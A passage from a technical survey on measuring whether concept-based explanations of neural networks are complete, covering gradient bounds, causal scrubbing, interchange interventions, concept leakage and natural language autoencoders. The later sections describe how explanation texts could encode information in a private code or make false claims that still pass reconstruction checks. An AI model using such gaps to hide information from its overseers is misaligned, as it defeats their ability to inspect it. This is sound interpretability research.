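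Suppose the unnamed coordinate R is independent of the concept scores. It is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is −4 for half the inputs and 4 for the other half. The model's output is 0 when R is below −1, 1 when R is above 1, and rises linearly in between. The output is therefore 0 or 1 with probability close to one half each, and the concepts do not help predict it. The true incompleteness is the output's entire variance, about 0.25.

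Only 0.13% of the activations lie on the slope, where the squared gradient is 1/4, so the average squared gradient is about 0.0003. An analyst who used the bound for standard normal activations would therefore report an incompleteness roughly 740 times too small. Adjusting for the variance of R, which is 17, raises the result only to 0.006. A sample of 500 activations has about an even chance of including none on the slope, in which case the estimate is exactly zero.

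The Poincaré inequality can hold for clustered data only with an extra factor C, the Poincaré constant, on the right side. In *Gradient-free Riemannian Langevin Sampler*, Baptista and Zahm (2026) prove that for two such clusters with means −h and h, C is at least e^(h²/3)/(1 + h²) after adjusting for the variance, when h is 1/2 or more. This lower bound is about 12 for h = 4 and about 3 trillion for h = 10. The logarithmic Sobolev constant is at least as large as the Poincaré constant, so the bound in bits fails too.

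Testing a decoder on fresh inputs does not give a misleading result, because the decoder can do no better than predict 0.5 every time, which gives a loss of about 0.25. The top answer is a simpler case. It changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero wherever the gradient is defined, and the gradient bounds do not apply.

C is hard to find for activations that are neither normal nor clearly clustered. Li, Marzouk and Zahm (2023), in *Principal feature detection via ϕ-Sobolev inequalities*, prove that the same gradient directions give bounds for a family of measures between KL divergence and its reverse. They note that the constants are known exactly only for certain distributions, and that bounding them requires a density with roughly a single peak. Teixeira Parente, Wallin and Wohlmuth (2019), in *Generalized bounds for active subspaces*, study cases where the Poincaré constants have no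 upper limit, including some with exponentially distributed inputs. They obtain finite constants by accepting a bound that shrinks more slowly as the gradients get smaller. Many network layers output exactly zero for a large share of inputs, which no normal distribution does, so setting C to 1 for such a layer does not give a guaranteed bound.

Even when the constant is known, the analyst has to estimate the average gradient from a sample. Zahm, Cui and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows with the rank of the gradient matrix, which can be much smaller than the number of coordinates. Their result assumes that very large gradients are rare. It also contains an unspecified numerical constant, so it does not give a sample size for a particular network.

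### Assumptions, costs and failures

Every bound in the table limits an average over one input distribution, so none of them rules out large errors on rare inputs or after a change of distribution.

| Bound | Assumptions | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder loss plus sampling margin | Independent fresh inputs; a loss with a known maximum | Training a decoder and running the model on thousands of fresh inputs | A weak decoder gives a high bound even for a complete list |
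| Lipschitz constant times reconstruction error | A finite, known Lipschitz constant; a reliable estimate of the reconstruction error | Training a decoder to rebuild the activation and bounding the head's constant | Deep heads can have astronomically large bounds |
| Poincaré bound on squared error | A smooth output; a known Poincaré constant for the activations given the scores | One gradient per input for each output | Separate clusters make the reported bound far too low; fast oscillations make it far too high |
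| Logarithmic Sobolev bound in bits | Smooth, positive answer probabilities; a known logarithmic Sobolev constant given the scores | One gradient of a sampled answer's log-probability per input | Separate clusters make the reported bound far too low |

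## Changing everything except the concepts

The certificates so far bound the error in predicting the model's output from the concept scores. But a concept can predict the output perfectly without having any effect on it. To find out what the model uses, an analyst has to change the activation and run the head again.

### Two directions that always agree

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, A₁ and A₂, that are equal for every input and whose common value is standard normal. The head computes F = A₂, and the only named concept is A₁.

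The concept score predicts the output perfectly, because A₁ = A₂ = F. The incompleteness is zero, the null hypothesis of every conditional independence test is true, and a decoder that repeats the score makes no errors on new inputs. But the concept has no effect on the output. Changing A₁ from 1 to 5 leaves the output at 1, while changing A₂ from 1 to 5 raises it to 5.

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen in a bird classifier. The concept "has red plumage" may be active in every picture of a cardinal even though the prediction depends on "has crest". If all the cardinals in the data have both, more pictures of them will not show which concept the prediction depends on.

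The average gradient outer product, one of the earlier methods, does reveal the problem. The gradient is (0, 1) everywhere, so it lies entirely outside the concept's span. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in each coordinate separately, including changes that never occur in the data.

### Interventional sufficiency

An intervention sets a quantity to a chosen value and breaks its dependence on whatever normally determines it, as Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*. In the example above, an analyst who observes that A₁ is 5 can infer that A₂ is also 5, but not if the analyst set A₁ to 5. Intervening on people or economies is difficult, but intervening on a network only requires overwriting some numbers. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that the result is deterministic for a fixed input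 and intervention, so a single experiment has no sampling error.

To test a list of concepts, the analyst keeps the concept scores and replaces the remainder. Let P be the projection onto the span of the concept vectors. Take an activation a from one input and a′ from another, and combine them:

a_new = Pa + (I − P)a′

a_new has the same scores as a, because the second term is perpendicular to every concept vector. The concepts are interventionally sufficient if g(a_new) = g(a) for every activation a in the data and every permitted replacement. In the worked example, where F = A₁ + A₂²/2 and only A₁ is named, keeping the first coordinate of (1, 2, 5) and taking the other two from (−3, 0, 1) gives (1, 0, 1). The output falls from 3 to 1, so A₁ is not interventionally sufficient.

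Two activations with equal scores but different outputs refute exact completeness, because a function of the scores gives only one output for each set of scores. Unlike a statistical rejection, this refutation has no error probability. If the head is continuous and the data fill the regions around both activations, many nearby pairs also have equal scores and different outputs, so the output is not a function of the scores on the input distribution. If one of the activations never occurs, the pair refutes only interventional sufficiency, as with (1, 1) and (1, 5) in the duplicated example.

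The analyst can't tell from a single pair how much the concepts miss on average. Such pairs are also hard to find among real inputs, since two photographs almost never have exactly the same scores. The analyst usually has to construct the second activation, which may be one that no input produces.

Some other definitions of sufficiency leave the remainder in place. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest set of concepts that preserves a prediction when they erase the other concepts in a fixed vocabulary. For one group of ship photographs, "harbour" alone was enough. But anything outside the vocabulary stays in the activation. If the skin network relied only on dark corners, erasing all three clinical concepts would not change its prediction, so the smallest sufficient set would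 be empty.

Bjøru and colleagues use Judea Pearl's probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that switching a concept on would produce the answer in cases where both are absent. Suppose a network answers "melanoma" if it detects irregular pigmentation or dark corners. Pigmentation then has a probability of sufficiency of 1, but a list containing only pigmentation is incomplete.

### Where the replacement values come from

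The analyst can draw the replacement remainder R′ from the whole data set or only from inputs with the same concept scores. The average squared change in the output is

J = E[(g(S, R) − g(S, R′))²]

where g(S, R) is the output for scores S and remainder R.

If R′ comes from inputs with the same scores, J equals twice the incompleteness Δ. This is because, given S, the two outputs are independent draws from the same distribution, and the average squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance. This kind of replacement therefore measures the same thing as the best possible decoder.

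If R′ comes from the whole data set, J can be much larger:

| Example, with only A₁ named | Δ | J, draws given the concept score | J, draws from the whole data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = A₁ + A₂²/2, independent coordinates | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| F = A₂, with A₁ = A₂ on all the data | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the first example, the remainder is independent of the score, so the two kinds of draw are equivalent. In the second, inputs with the same A₁ also have the same A₂, so replacing one with another doesn't change the output. A draw from the whole data set gives A₂ a value unrelated to A₁, which changes the output.

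The two results are useful for different questions. Suppose the network uses dark corners, which always occur with rulers at the clinic, and the list contains only "ruler". Drawing the remainder from other photographs with rulers leaves the output unchanged, which correctly shows that rulers predict the output at this clinic. Drawing it from all photographs often removes the dark corners and changes the output. An auditor needs the second result to know what the network would do at a clinic without rulers.

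J is at least Δ for any choice of R′ that doesn't depend on the real remainder once the scores are known. In that case, g(S, R′) is a prediction of F from the concept scores with some added randomness, and it can't beat the best prediction from those scores. Swapping remainders can therefore provide a certificate without a trained decoder. If the response is a probability, each squared change lies between 0 and 1, so the sampling margin for independent pairs of fresh inputs is the same as for a decoder's loss. But a large J does not prove that the list is incomplete, as the duplicated example shows.

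### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turns this kind of replacement into a general test of explanations. The analyst first states which parts of the network represent which properties of the input, and which parts don't matter. The test then works as follows:

1. Pick a reference input.
2. For each part that supposedly represents a property, use its value on a random input that agrees with the reference input on that property.
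3. For the parts that supposedly don't matter, use their values on another random input.
4. Apply the same replacements to the earlier computations that feed into each part.
5. Run the rest of the model, record the loss, and average over many reference inputs.

If the explanation is right, these replacements should not change the average loss. The result is usually a percentage, where 100% is the intact model's loss and 0% is the loss after randomly shuffling the labels. To test a list of concepts, the analyst can split the activation into its projection onto the concepts' span and the remainder, and hypothesize that only the projection matters.

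Redwood Research draws replacements from real inputs instead of setting parts of the network to zero or to their average. An average can fall where there are no real activations, such as halfway between two clusters. Using the average also removes variation that the model may depend on.

Their first test was a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. They had already studied it by other methods. The first of their explanation's three claims was that three attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, pass the important information to the output. Two check that the numbers of open and close parentheses are equal and that the sequence starts with an open one, and the third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative. The other two claims specified how the heads compute these checks. A more detailed explanation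 permits more replacements, so it can fail in more ways. Adding one of these two claims to the first recovered 88% of the performance and adding the other recovered 84%, but all three together recovered only 72%.

They also tested an explanation of how a two-layer language model continues repeated text, for example by predicting B after "AB … A". The simple explanation recovered 35% of the model's performance. Allowing information to flow through several more pathways raised this to 86%.

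A good result still doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. The method compares average losses, not the outputs for each input, so errors can cancel. For example, a component that usually corrects mistakes may hurt performance on the inputs being studied. Scrubbing it then lowers the loss, which can hide the damage from scrubbing another component that the explanation wrongly omits. Comparing each scrubbed output with the original one would avoid this, just as agreement is a better measure than accuracy for a decoder.

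The method also cannot separate two properties that always occur together in the data. In the duplicated example, it rejects the claim that the coordinate A₁ matters and A₂ doesn't. But if the analyst correctly identifies A₂ as the relevant coordinate and wrongly names it "ruler" instead of "dark corners", every permitted replacement preserves the output. Replacements must also agree exactly on a property, which rarely happens with continuous concept scores.

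One of the method's authors later commented that its main contribution was negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability research a few months afterward. The author doubted that anyone would produce very faithful explanations of models beyond toy examples. In reply, a commenter pointed out that explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up well under similar tests. The 72% result partly supports the author's doubt, since the model was tiny and the researchers had already studied it closely.

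### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention also combines two inputs, but researchers use it to check a proposed algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the general theory, in which an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as corresponding interventions on the network.

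For example, a model might add two-digit numbers by computing the sum of the ones digits, the sum of the tens digits, and whether to carry a one. The analyst runs the model on a base input, 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and on a source input, 18 + 11, which doesn't. The analyst then copies the part of the activation that supposedly represents the carry from the source run into the base run. If the explanation is right, the answer changes from 91 to 81. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such experiments in which the model gives the answer that the explanation predicts.

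The relevant part of the activation may be spread across several coordinates. Distributed alignment search, the standard method for finding it, keeps the network's parameters fixed and learns a rotation of the activation space that makes these experiments succeed as often as possible.

If the proposed algorithm is "compute the concept scores, then answer from them alone", this tests interventional sufficiency. Copying the source's concept scores into the base should always produce the source's answer, whatever the base's remainder is. In the addition algorithm, the answer also depends on the base's digits. High accuracy there shows that the copied part has the predicted effect, but not that the explanation includes everything else that matters.

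### The Sidechannel Independence Score

In a concept bottleneck model, the head receives only the concept scores, so there is no remainder to replace. Many newer versions add a sidechannel, which passes extra information from the input to the head to improve accuracy. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures how much such a model depends on its sidechannel by running it in two modes.

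In default mode, the model uses both the concepts c and the sidechannel value z for the input x:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z)

The sum runs over all values of c and z. Bottleneck mode replaces p(z | x) with p(z), which is the same for every input, so the answer can depend on the input only through the concepts. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the two modes give the same answer.

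An SIS of 1 means the concepts are complete for the model's top answer, but a lower score does not show that they are incomplete. Suppose the correct answer is the parity of two yes-or-no concepts, which a linear head cannot compute from them. The model can solve the task by using the sidechannel to send combinations such as "the first concept but not the second". Its SIS is then low even though the concepts contain all the necessary information.

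Debot and Marra tested several kinds of sidechannel model on two datasets. On CelebA, which has 200,000 photographs of celebrities, the models had to predict whether a person was male, young or attractive from other facial attributes, which don't fully determine these labels. On the other dataset, the models had to add two handwritten digits. The concepts were the identities of the two digits, which fully determine the sum. To keep extra information out of the concept scores, Debot and Marra rounded each score to "present" or "absent".

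Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even when the concepts were sufficient and the head was flexible enough to use them. Debot and Marra then added a training penalty for differences between the two modes. With the penalty, flexible models could add digits accurately without the sidechannel. Linear models could be accurate or independent of the sidechannel, but not both. On CelebA, the best linear model's accuracy was 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. With the penalty, its largest weights for predicting "young" also moved from unnamed sidechannel units to concepts such as gray hair.

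The comparison between models with and without the penalty is not entirely fair. Models trained with the penalty learned the fixed sidechannel value used in bottleneck mode. For models trained without it whose sidechannel is a vector, Debot and Marra used the average sidechannel value over the training data. The head may never have received anything like that average, so some of the disagreement could come from its unfamiliarity.

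The sampling error is also larger than the paper suggests. It uses Hoeffding's inequality to give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62% for a measured SIS of 60% on 1,000 inputs. The two-sided margin is in fact

√(ln 40 / (2 × 1,000)) ≈ 0.043

so the interval runs from 55.7% to 64.3%. A margin of two points requires about 4,600 inputs.

Debot and Marra contrast SIS with the concept completeness score of Havasi and colleagues, which is different from the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues. Havasi and colleagues' score is the information that the concepts provide about the answer, divided by the information that the concepts and the input provide together. Estimating it involves drawing the sidechannel value from its distribution given the concepts. If the head uses only one sidechannel unit, and the concepts happen to determine that unit's value, the score is 1 even though the head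 ignores the concepts. This is the same problem as the duplicated direction, but in a trained model. SIS detects the dependence on the sidechannel because it replaces the sidechannel value with one that doesn't depend on the concepts.

### Activations that no input produces

The main objection to these experiments is that the combined activation may be one the network never produces. The network's output may then reveal little about how it normally works.

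Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily swapping coordinates between natural activations can produce an unnatural one. Suppose the activations fill a disk of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the center and so outside the disk. They prove that enough swaps will produce a point outside almost any region except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes. They also tested three common intervention methods on trained networks, and each produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other.

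Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect the later computation, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Whether it is harmful also depends on the claim being tested.

The danger for a completeness test is a false alarm. Suppose A₁ and A₂ are again always equal, but the head outputs A₁ when they differ by less than 1 and 0 otherwise. The concept A₁ is complete, and the head uses it. Replacing A₂ with a random draw makes the coordinates differ by more than 1 about 48% of the time, and the output then becomes 0. The test marks the list as incomplete because of a rule that never applies to a real input. On real inputs, this head behaves exactly like the one that computes F = A₂, so no experiment limited to natural activations can tell them apart.

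An unnatural activation cannot make an incomplete list pass, because J is always at least Δ, but it can make a single direction look like the place where a network stores a concept. Makelov and colleagues (2024) called this an interpretability illusion. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for some inputs and −1 for others, but the head ignores it. The second coordinate is always 0 in the data, and the head outputs its value. If an analyst copies the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 from the activation (1, 0) into (−1, 0), the result is (0, 1), and the output changes from 0 to 1. The diagonal seems to carry the property that separates the inputs, although changing the first coordinate alone has no effect and the second never varies in the data.

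Replacing everything except the diagonal component turns (−1, 0) into (0, −1) and changes the output to −1, so the diagonal component does not determine the output by itself.

Wu and colleagues replied that a successful intervention may legitimately involve directions that the later layers ignore. As Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) summarize the reply in *Parasite Features*, the direction in which earlier layers represent a concept need not be perpendicular to the directions that later layers ignore. When it isn't, an analyst who copies the whole concept also copies a part that has no effect. This seems right, so using ignored directions doesn't by itself invalidate a result. But the reply doesn't provide a way to recognize the bad cases. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.

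Grant and colleagues reduce the problem by adding a penalty that keeps changed activations close to natural ones. In a language model with seven billion parameters, the penalty lowered the divergence without making the interventions less accurate. For a completeness test, the analyst can instead draw remainders from inputs with similar concept scores. This makes the combined activations more realistic, but it makes the test less able to detect a duplicated direction. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) therefore treats sufficiency as relative to the intervention, among other choices. Reporting results for both kinds of draw would at least show how much they depend on the kind of draw.

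### Maps that fit any algorithm

The result also depends on how one defines the remainder, which so far has been the part of the activation perpendicular to the concept vectors. In the duplicated example, an analyst could instead describe the activation by A₁ and the difference A₂ − A₁. The difference is zero for every input, so swapping it between inputs changes nothing, and A₁ passes even when replacements are drawn from the whole data set. Both descriptions contain the same information, since a linear formula converts each into the other.

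More flexible descriptions make the problem much worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study interchange interventions in which an invertible function, the alignment map, first converts the activation into new coordinates. They prove that if this map can be any such function, every algorithm for the task is an abstraction of every network, under five assumptions:

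- There are at most as many possible inputs as whole numbers, which is true of text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that a sufficiently complicated map can determine the input from the activation and assign the algorithm's variables the correct values. The third means that, after a swap, the map can produce an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

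Sutter and colleagues found that such maps are learnable in practice. In one task, Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters had to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. With a nonlinear map, the interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even for untrained models with random parameters, which cannot do the task. With a linear map, the accuracy followed the model's ability more closely during training.

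One reply is that these maps overfit. The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences used names that weren't in the training sentences, so testing on new kinds of input is a useful check. The maps did, however, generalize to new sentences with familiar names. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network represents the relevant concepts linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

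Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Parasite Features* describes an ordinary language model with one extra unit that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman, but isn't connected to anything later in the model. A linear map can combine this unit with the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping the combined feature between sentences then seems to show that the subject's gender determines whether the model writes "is" or "are".

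The paper reports similar behavior in trained models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it uses a map slightly more flexible than a rotation to find a two-dimensional subspace that seemed to represent the carry in two-digit addition. Swapping values within this subspace changed the tens digit as predicted. But removing the subspace only reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random subspaces left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The model seems to depend on the subspace very little, if at all, though other components may have compensated for its removal.

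## Concept scores that carry more than their names say

The alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues studied could fit any algorithm because they were free to encode almost anything. Concept scores can have the same freedom, so a score may pass every test of completeness only because it contains far more information than its name suggests.

### Trivial and minimal sufficiency

The whole activation is sufficient for every response, since the head receives nothing else. A single number can be sufficient too. Suppose an activation has the coordinates 0.2715… and 0.8093…, and a score alternates their digits:

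S = 0.28701953…

Separating the digits recovers both coordinates, so this one score determines the output of any head. The same method works for 25,088 coordinates if a reversible function first maps each one to the range from 0 to 1.

Such a score can also predict a concept perfectly. Suppose the activation reveals whether a photograph shows stripes. We put a 9 in front of the score's digits if there are stripes and a 1 if there aren't, which gives 0.9287… or 0.1287…. Striped photographs then get high scores and others get low ones, so an analyst might well name the score "stripes". A list containing only "stripes" would be complete, even if stripes had no effect on the output. An inner product with a fixed vector cannot interleave digits, but the scores in a bottleneck model come from a deep network, which can compute much more complicated functions.

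Statisticians exclude surplus information by requiring a minimal sufficient score, one that can be computed from any other sufficient score. A deterministic output F is minimal because it is sufficient and can be computed from any other sufficient score. If the model samples its answer, the list of answer probabilities is minimal for the same reason. In the worked example, where F = A₁ + A₂²/2, the pair (A₁, A₂) is sufficient but not minimal, because many pairs give the same F.

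Building a list in stages can also keep more information than needed. In an example from *Sufficient Dimension Reduction with Multimodal Predictor Objects*, the response depends only on the sum of two quantities, plus noise. Reducing each quantity separately keeps both, although the sum would be enough.

A minimal score contains no surplus information, but it can still be hard to interpret, because any reversible recoding of it, such as replacing F with F³, is also minimal. Requiring minimality can even make an explanation worse. A reader learns more about how the model works from the pair A₁ and A₂² than from F, but the pair is not minimal.

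### Labels, scores and names

In a bottleneck model, a concept such as "bone spurs" has a label, a score and a name. The label is the radiologist's yes or no for a particular x-ray. The score is the number the network computes, such as 0.83, and the name is the phrase a reader sees next to that number. Completeness depends only on the scores, but a reader assumes from the name that the score reflects only the label.

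A score leaks if it predicts the task better than the true concept does. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. Training rewards accurate recommendations, so the model may encode signs of spread in the score for tumor grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change this information too.

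Leakage can hide the fact that a bottleneck model's named concepts are insufficient for its output, though it doesn't make the model's scores any less sufficient.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage separately for each concept. Let C be a concept's label, S its score and Y the true answer to the task (not the model's output). Their concepts-task leakage score is

CTL = max(0, [I(S; Y) − I(C; Y)] / H(Y))

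where I is mutual information and H is entropy. A second measure, interconcept leakage, makes a similar comparison between pairs of concepts, to see whether their scores are more closely related than their labels.

Suppose Y is 1 when at least one of two concepts is present, and each is present in half the inputs, independently of the other. Knowing the first concept's label removes 38% of the uncertainty about Y. Now suppose the first concept's score is 0.9 when that concept is present. When it is absent, the score is 0.3 if the second concept is present and 0.1 if not. A cutoff of 0.5 identifies the first concept perfectly, but the full score also removes all the uncertainty about Y, so CTL is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. Parisini and colleagues trained models on a task of this form. When training gave concept errors little weight, the first concept's score became a very strong predictor of both the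 answer and the second concept.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) measures leakage for all the concepts together, using the conditional mutual information I(Y; S | C), where S and C now stand for all the scores and all the labels. This is the information the scores give about the answer beyond what the labels give. In the example above it is zero, because the two labels already determine Y. The measure therefore detects only information from outside the list, while CTL also detects a score that carries information about another listed concept. A leak from outside the list shows that the named concepts are incomplete for the task, whereas a leak between listed concepts shows only that a name is misleading.

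CTL can also miss leaks that the joint measure would detect. Suppose the list omits a property M that determines Y, and the input contains an irrelevant random bit N. One score could encode N and another the parity of N and M. Neither score alone would reveal anything about M, so CTL would be zero for both, but the two scores together would determine M.

Makonnen and colleagues estimate their measure by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true concepts and the scores, then subtracting the second's average log loss from the first's. Each loss includes its classifier's own error, so the difference can be too high or too low. They tested the method on synthetic data with 50 or 200 concepts and 30 levels of leakage. In nearly all settings, the estimates fell as the true leakage fell, but a few were negative, which the true value cannot be. These results are good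 evidence that the method detects trends in leakage, but not that it measures the exact amount.

Parisini and colleagues checked their measures by replacing every score with the true concept value, which lowers the accuracy of a head that relies on leaked information. On one synthetic dataset, two models had almost the same concept accuracy (99.3% and 99.5%) and task accuracy (99.0% and 99.1%). With the true concepts, the first matched a head trained on them, while the second fell 30 percentage points short. Across eight datasets, CTL's correlation with this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was always statistically significant. The lowest value was for photographs of skin lesions, where an older leakage measure had a correlation of −0.06.

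Both measures rely on the label capturing everything the concept's name means. But bone spurs vary in size, and a yes-or-no label omits this. If larger spurs indicate worse arthritis, a score that reflects size will predict the task better than the label does. Both measures would count this as leakage, although a radiologist would probably consider size part of the concept.

### Bottlenecks without a limit on information

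Training pulls each score in a bottleneck model toward its label but doesn't penalize other information in the score. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) conclude in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that these models have no real bottleneck. In the worst case, one score could encode the entire input and still meet the training objective, much like the "stripes" score above.

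They therefore train each score to be minimal sufficient for its own label. This ties the score to a meaning, which minimality for the response does not, because the meaning comes from the people who labeled the concept. Their method adds random noise to each score and penalizes the score's distance from a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. If each score differs from its target only by the noise, it contains no information beyond the label.

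To test whether concept scores carry extra information, Almudévar and colleagues left some properties off the concept list and measured how much the scores reduced uncertainty about those properties, beyond what the true concepts did. On computer-generated images of colored shapes, the scores from an ordinary bottleneck model removed 18% of the uncertainty about the colors of the floor and walls, and 21% of the uncertainty about orientation, which was irrelevant to the task. A strong penalty reduced both figures to zero, but the model's accuracy at naming the shape fell from 100% to 30%.

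With a weak penalty, the figure for the floor and wall colors was only 2.5%, yet accuracy was still 100%. The listed concepts alone seem to allow only about 30% accuracy, so the scores must have contained the answer. A test that looks for particular omitted properties can therefore miss most of a leak.

The method was also much less effective on real photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, even the strong penalty lowered leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%, and accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%.

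### A case for leakage

The concept list limits how accurate a model can be if it cannot leak, so *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that some leakage is desirable when the list is incomplete, as it usually is. In one experiment, models had 22 of the usual 112 concepts for identifying bird species. A model designed not to leak was right 47.6% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a model with 500 extra, unnamed units, which predicted the concepts about equally well.

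The paper calls leakage benign if two conditions hold. First, the extra information must supply information about the answer that the true concepts lack. Second, the information about each named concept must be in a known part of the representation, so that a user can correct that concept without destroying the rest of the information.

Such corrections do not always work on leaky models. In the bird experiment, some models hardly improved when users supplied the true concepts. The paper solves this by adding a training penalty for wrong answers the model gives when all the concepts are set to their true values. The model with 500 unnamed units then responded well to corrections.

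It also used the named concepts much as the model without leakage did. For each species, the two models shared on average 4.3 of their five largest weights, compared with 4.5 for two training runs of the non-leaky model. Without the penalty, the average overlap was 2.0. But comparing the five largest weights is a poor way to measure the combined effect of 500 smaller ones. The gain of almost 26 percentage points had to come from information outside the 22 concepts.

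The paper answers that a partial explanation is still useful, and that removing the leakage would make the model less accurate without making the explanation more complete. This is a good reason to build such models, but it doesn't make their concept lists complete.

### Residual channels

The 500 unnamed units are an example of a residual channel, a kind of sidechannel. Other designs compute a second prediction from the original activation and add it to the one based on concepts. Incremental residual models first find directions for the information that the concepts don't capture, then try to match those directions with additional named concepts. Keeping this information separate from the concept scores lets an analyst measure how much the answers depend on it, for example with the Sidechannel Independence Score.

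A residual channel can undermine corrections, because it may still contain evidence for the concept value that the user has just changed. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore update the channel along with the concepts. For each input, their model predicts a joint normal distribution over the concepts and the residual units. If a user changes a concept's value from its predicted mean μ_c to z, the mean of a residual unit moves from μ_r to

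μ_r + (σ_rc / σ_cc)(z − μ_c)

where σ_rc is the covariance of the unit and the concept, and σ_cc is the concept's variance. With a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6, raising the concept from −1 to 2 raises the residual unit by 1.8. The model then samples a 0 or 1 for each concept and residual unit that the user has not set.

When a concept score also carries information about other features, correcting it is more useful to the model but harder to interpret. Correcting "irregular pigmentation" also changes whatever tends to accompany it, as if the model had observed the pigmentation, so the change in the answer doesn't isolate the effect of pigmentation.

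In a test with animal photographs, Marcou and colleagues kept only 9 of 85 concepts. Their model with 20 residual units was 91.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a similar model without residual units. A linear classifier given the true values of the nine concepts reached only 76.2%. Since the model with residual units also has a linear head, over 15 percentage points of its accuracy must come from information outside the nine concepts.

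They also tried 500 residual units on the birds. Correcting the concepts hardly changed the accuracy without a penalty like the one described above, but with the penalty, corrections worked about as well as with 20 units. The main drawback is that nobody knows what the residual units mean. The number of covariances also grows quickly, and with 22 concepts and 500 residual units there are about 136,000 for each input.

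### Putting activations into words

A natural language autoencoder replaces the fixed list of concepts with text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds one from two modified copies of the language model it explains. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a short description in English. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

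Their measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

1 − E‖A − Â‖² / E‖A − Ā‖²

where Â is the rebuilt activation and Ā the average activation. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, which would make the text sufficient for every response. For three of Anthropic's Claude models it was between 0.6 and 0.8. The remaining 20% to 40% of the variance may or may not affect the model's output.

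This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁷⁵⁰ different texts of 150 tokens, so the text could carry information in a private code. To keep the descriptions readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both parts on summaries written by Claude, then penalize the verbalizer for departing too far from that style.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can be enough to rebuild an activation and still contain a false claim about it. Suppose a description states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the activation. If so, replacing the second with a false account of the activation's purpose would barely affect the reconstruction.

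Experiments in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* support this objection. The paper compares an autoencoder trained in the usual way with one whose training started from deliberately false descriptions. They explained 70% and 68%, respectively, of the variance in the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A Claude model judged 99.3% of the second autoencoder's claims about the input text to be untrue. Only 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims were true, down from 21% before the reconstruction training. One likely reason the second autoencoder reconstructed the activations almost as well is that even its false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that part of the description matters most for reconstruction.

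These figures come from one small model and a small training set. For a larger Claude model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, but only 24% of claims about details were. Even so, the larger model's autoencoder explained less variance than the two small ones, so better reconstruction does not mean more truthful descriptions.

The best reply is that reconstruction need not be the only test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the descriptions as hypotheses and check them in other ways. For example, when Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, the description suggested it planned to end with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to Claude's own activation. Claude then ended the line with the new rhyme about half the time.

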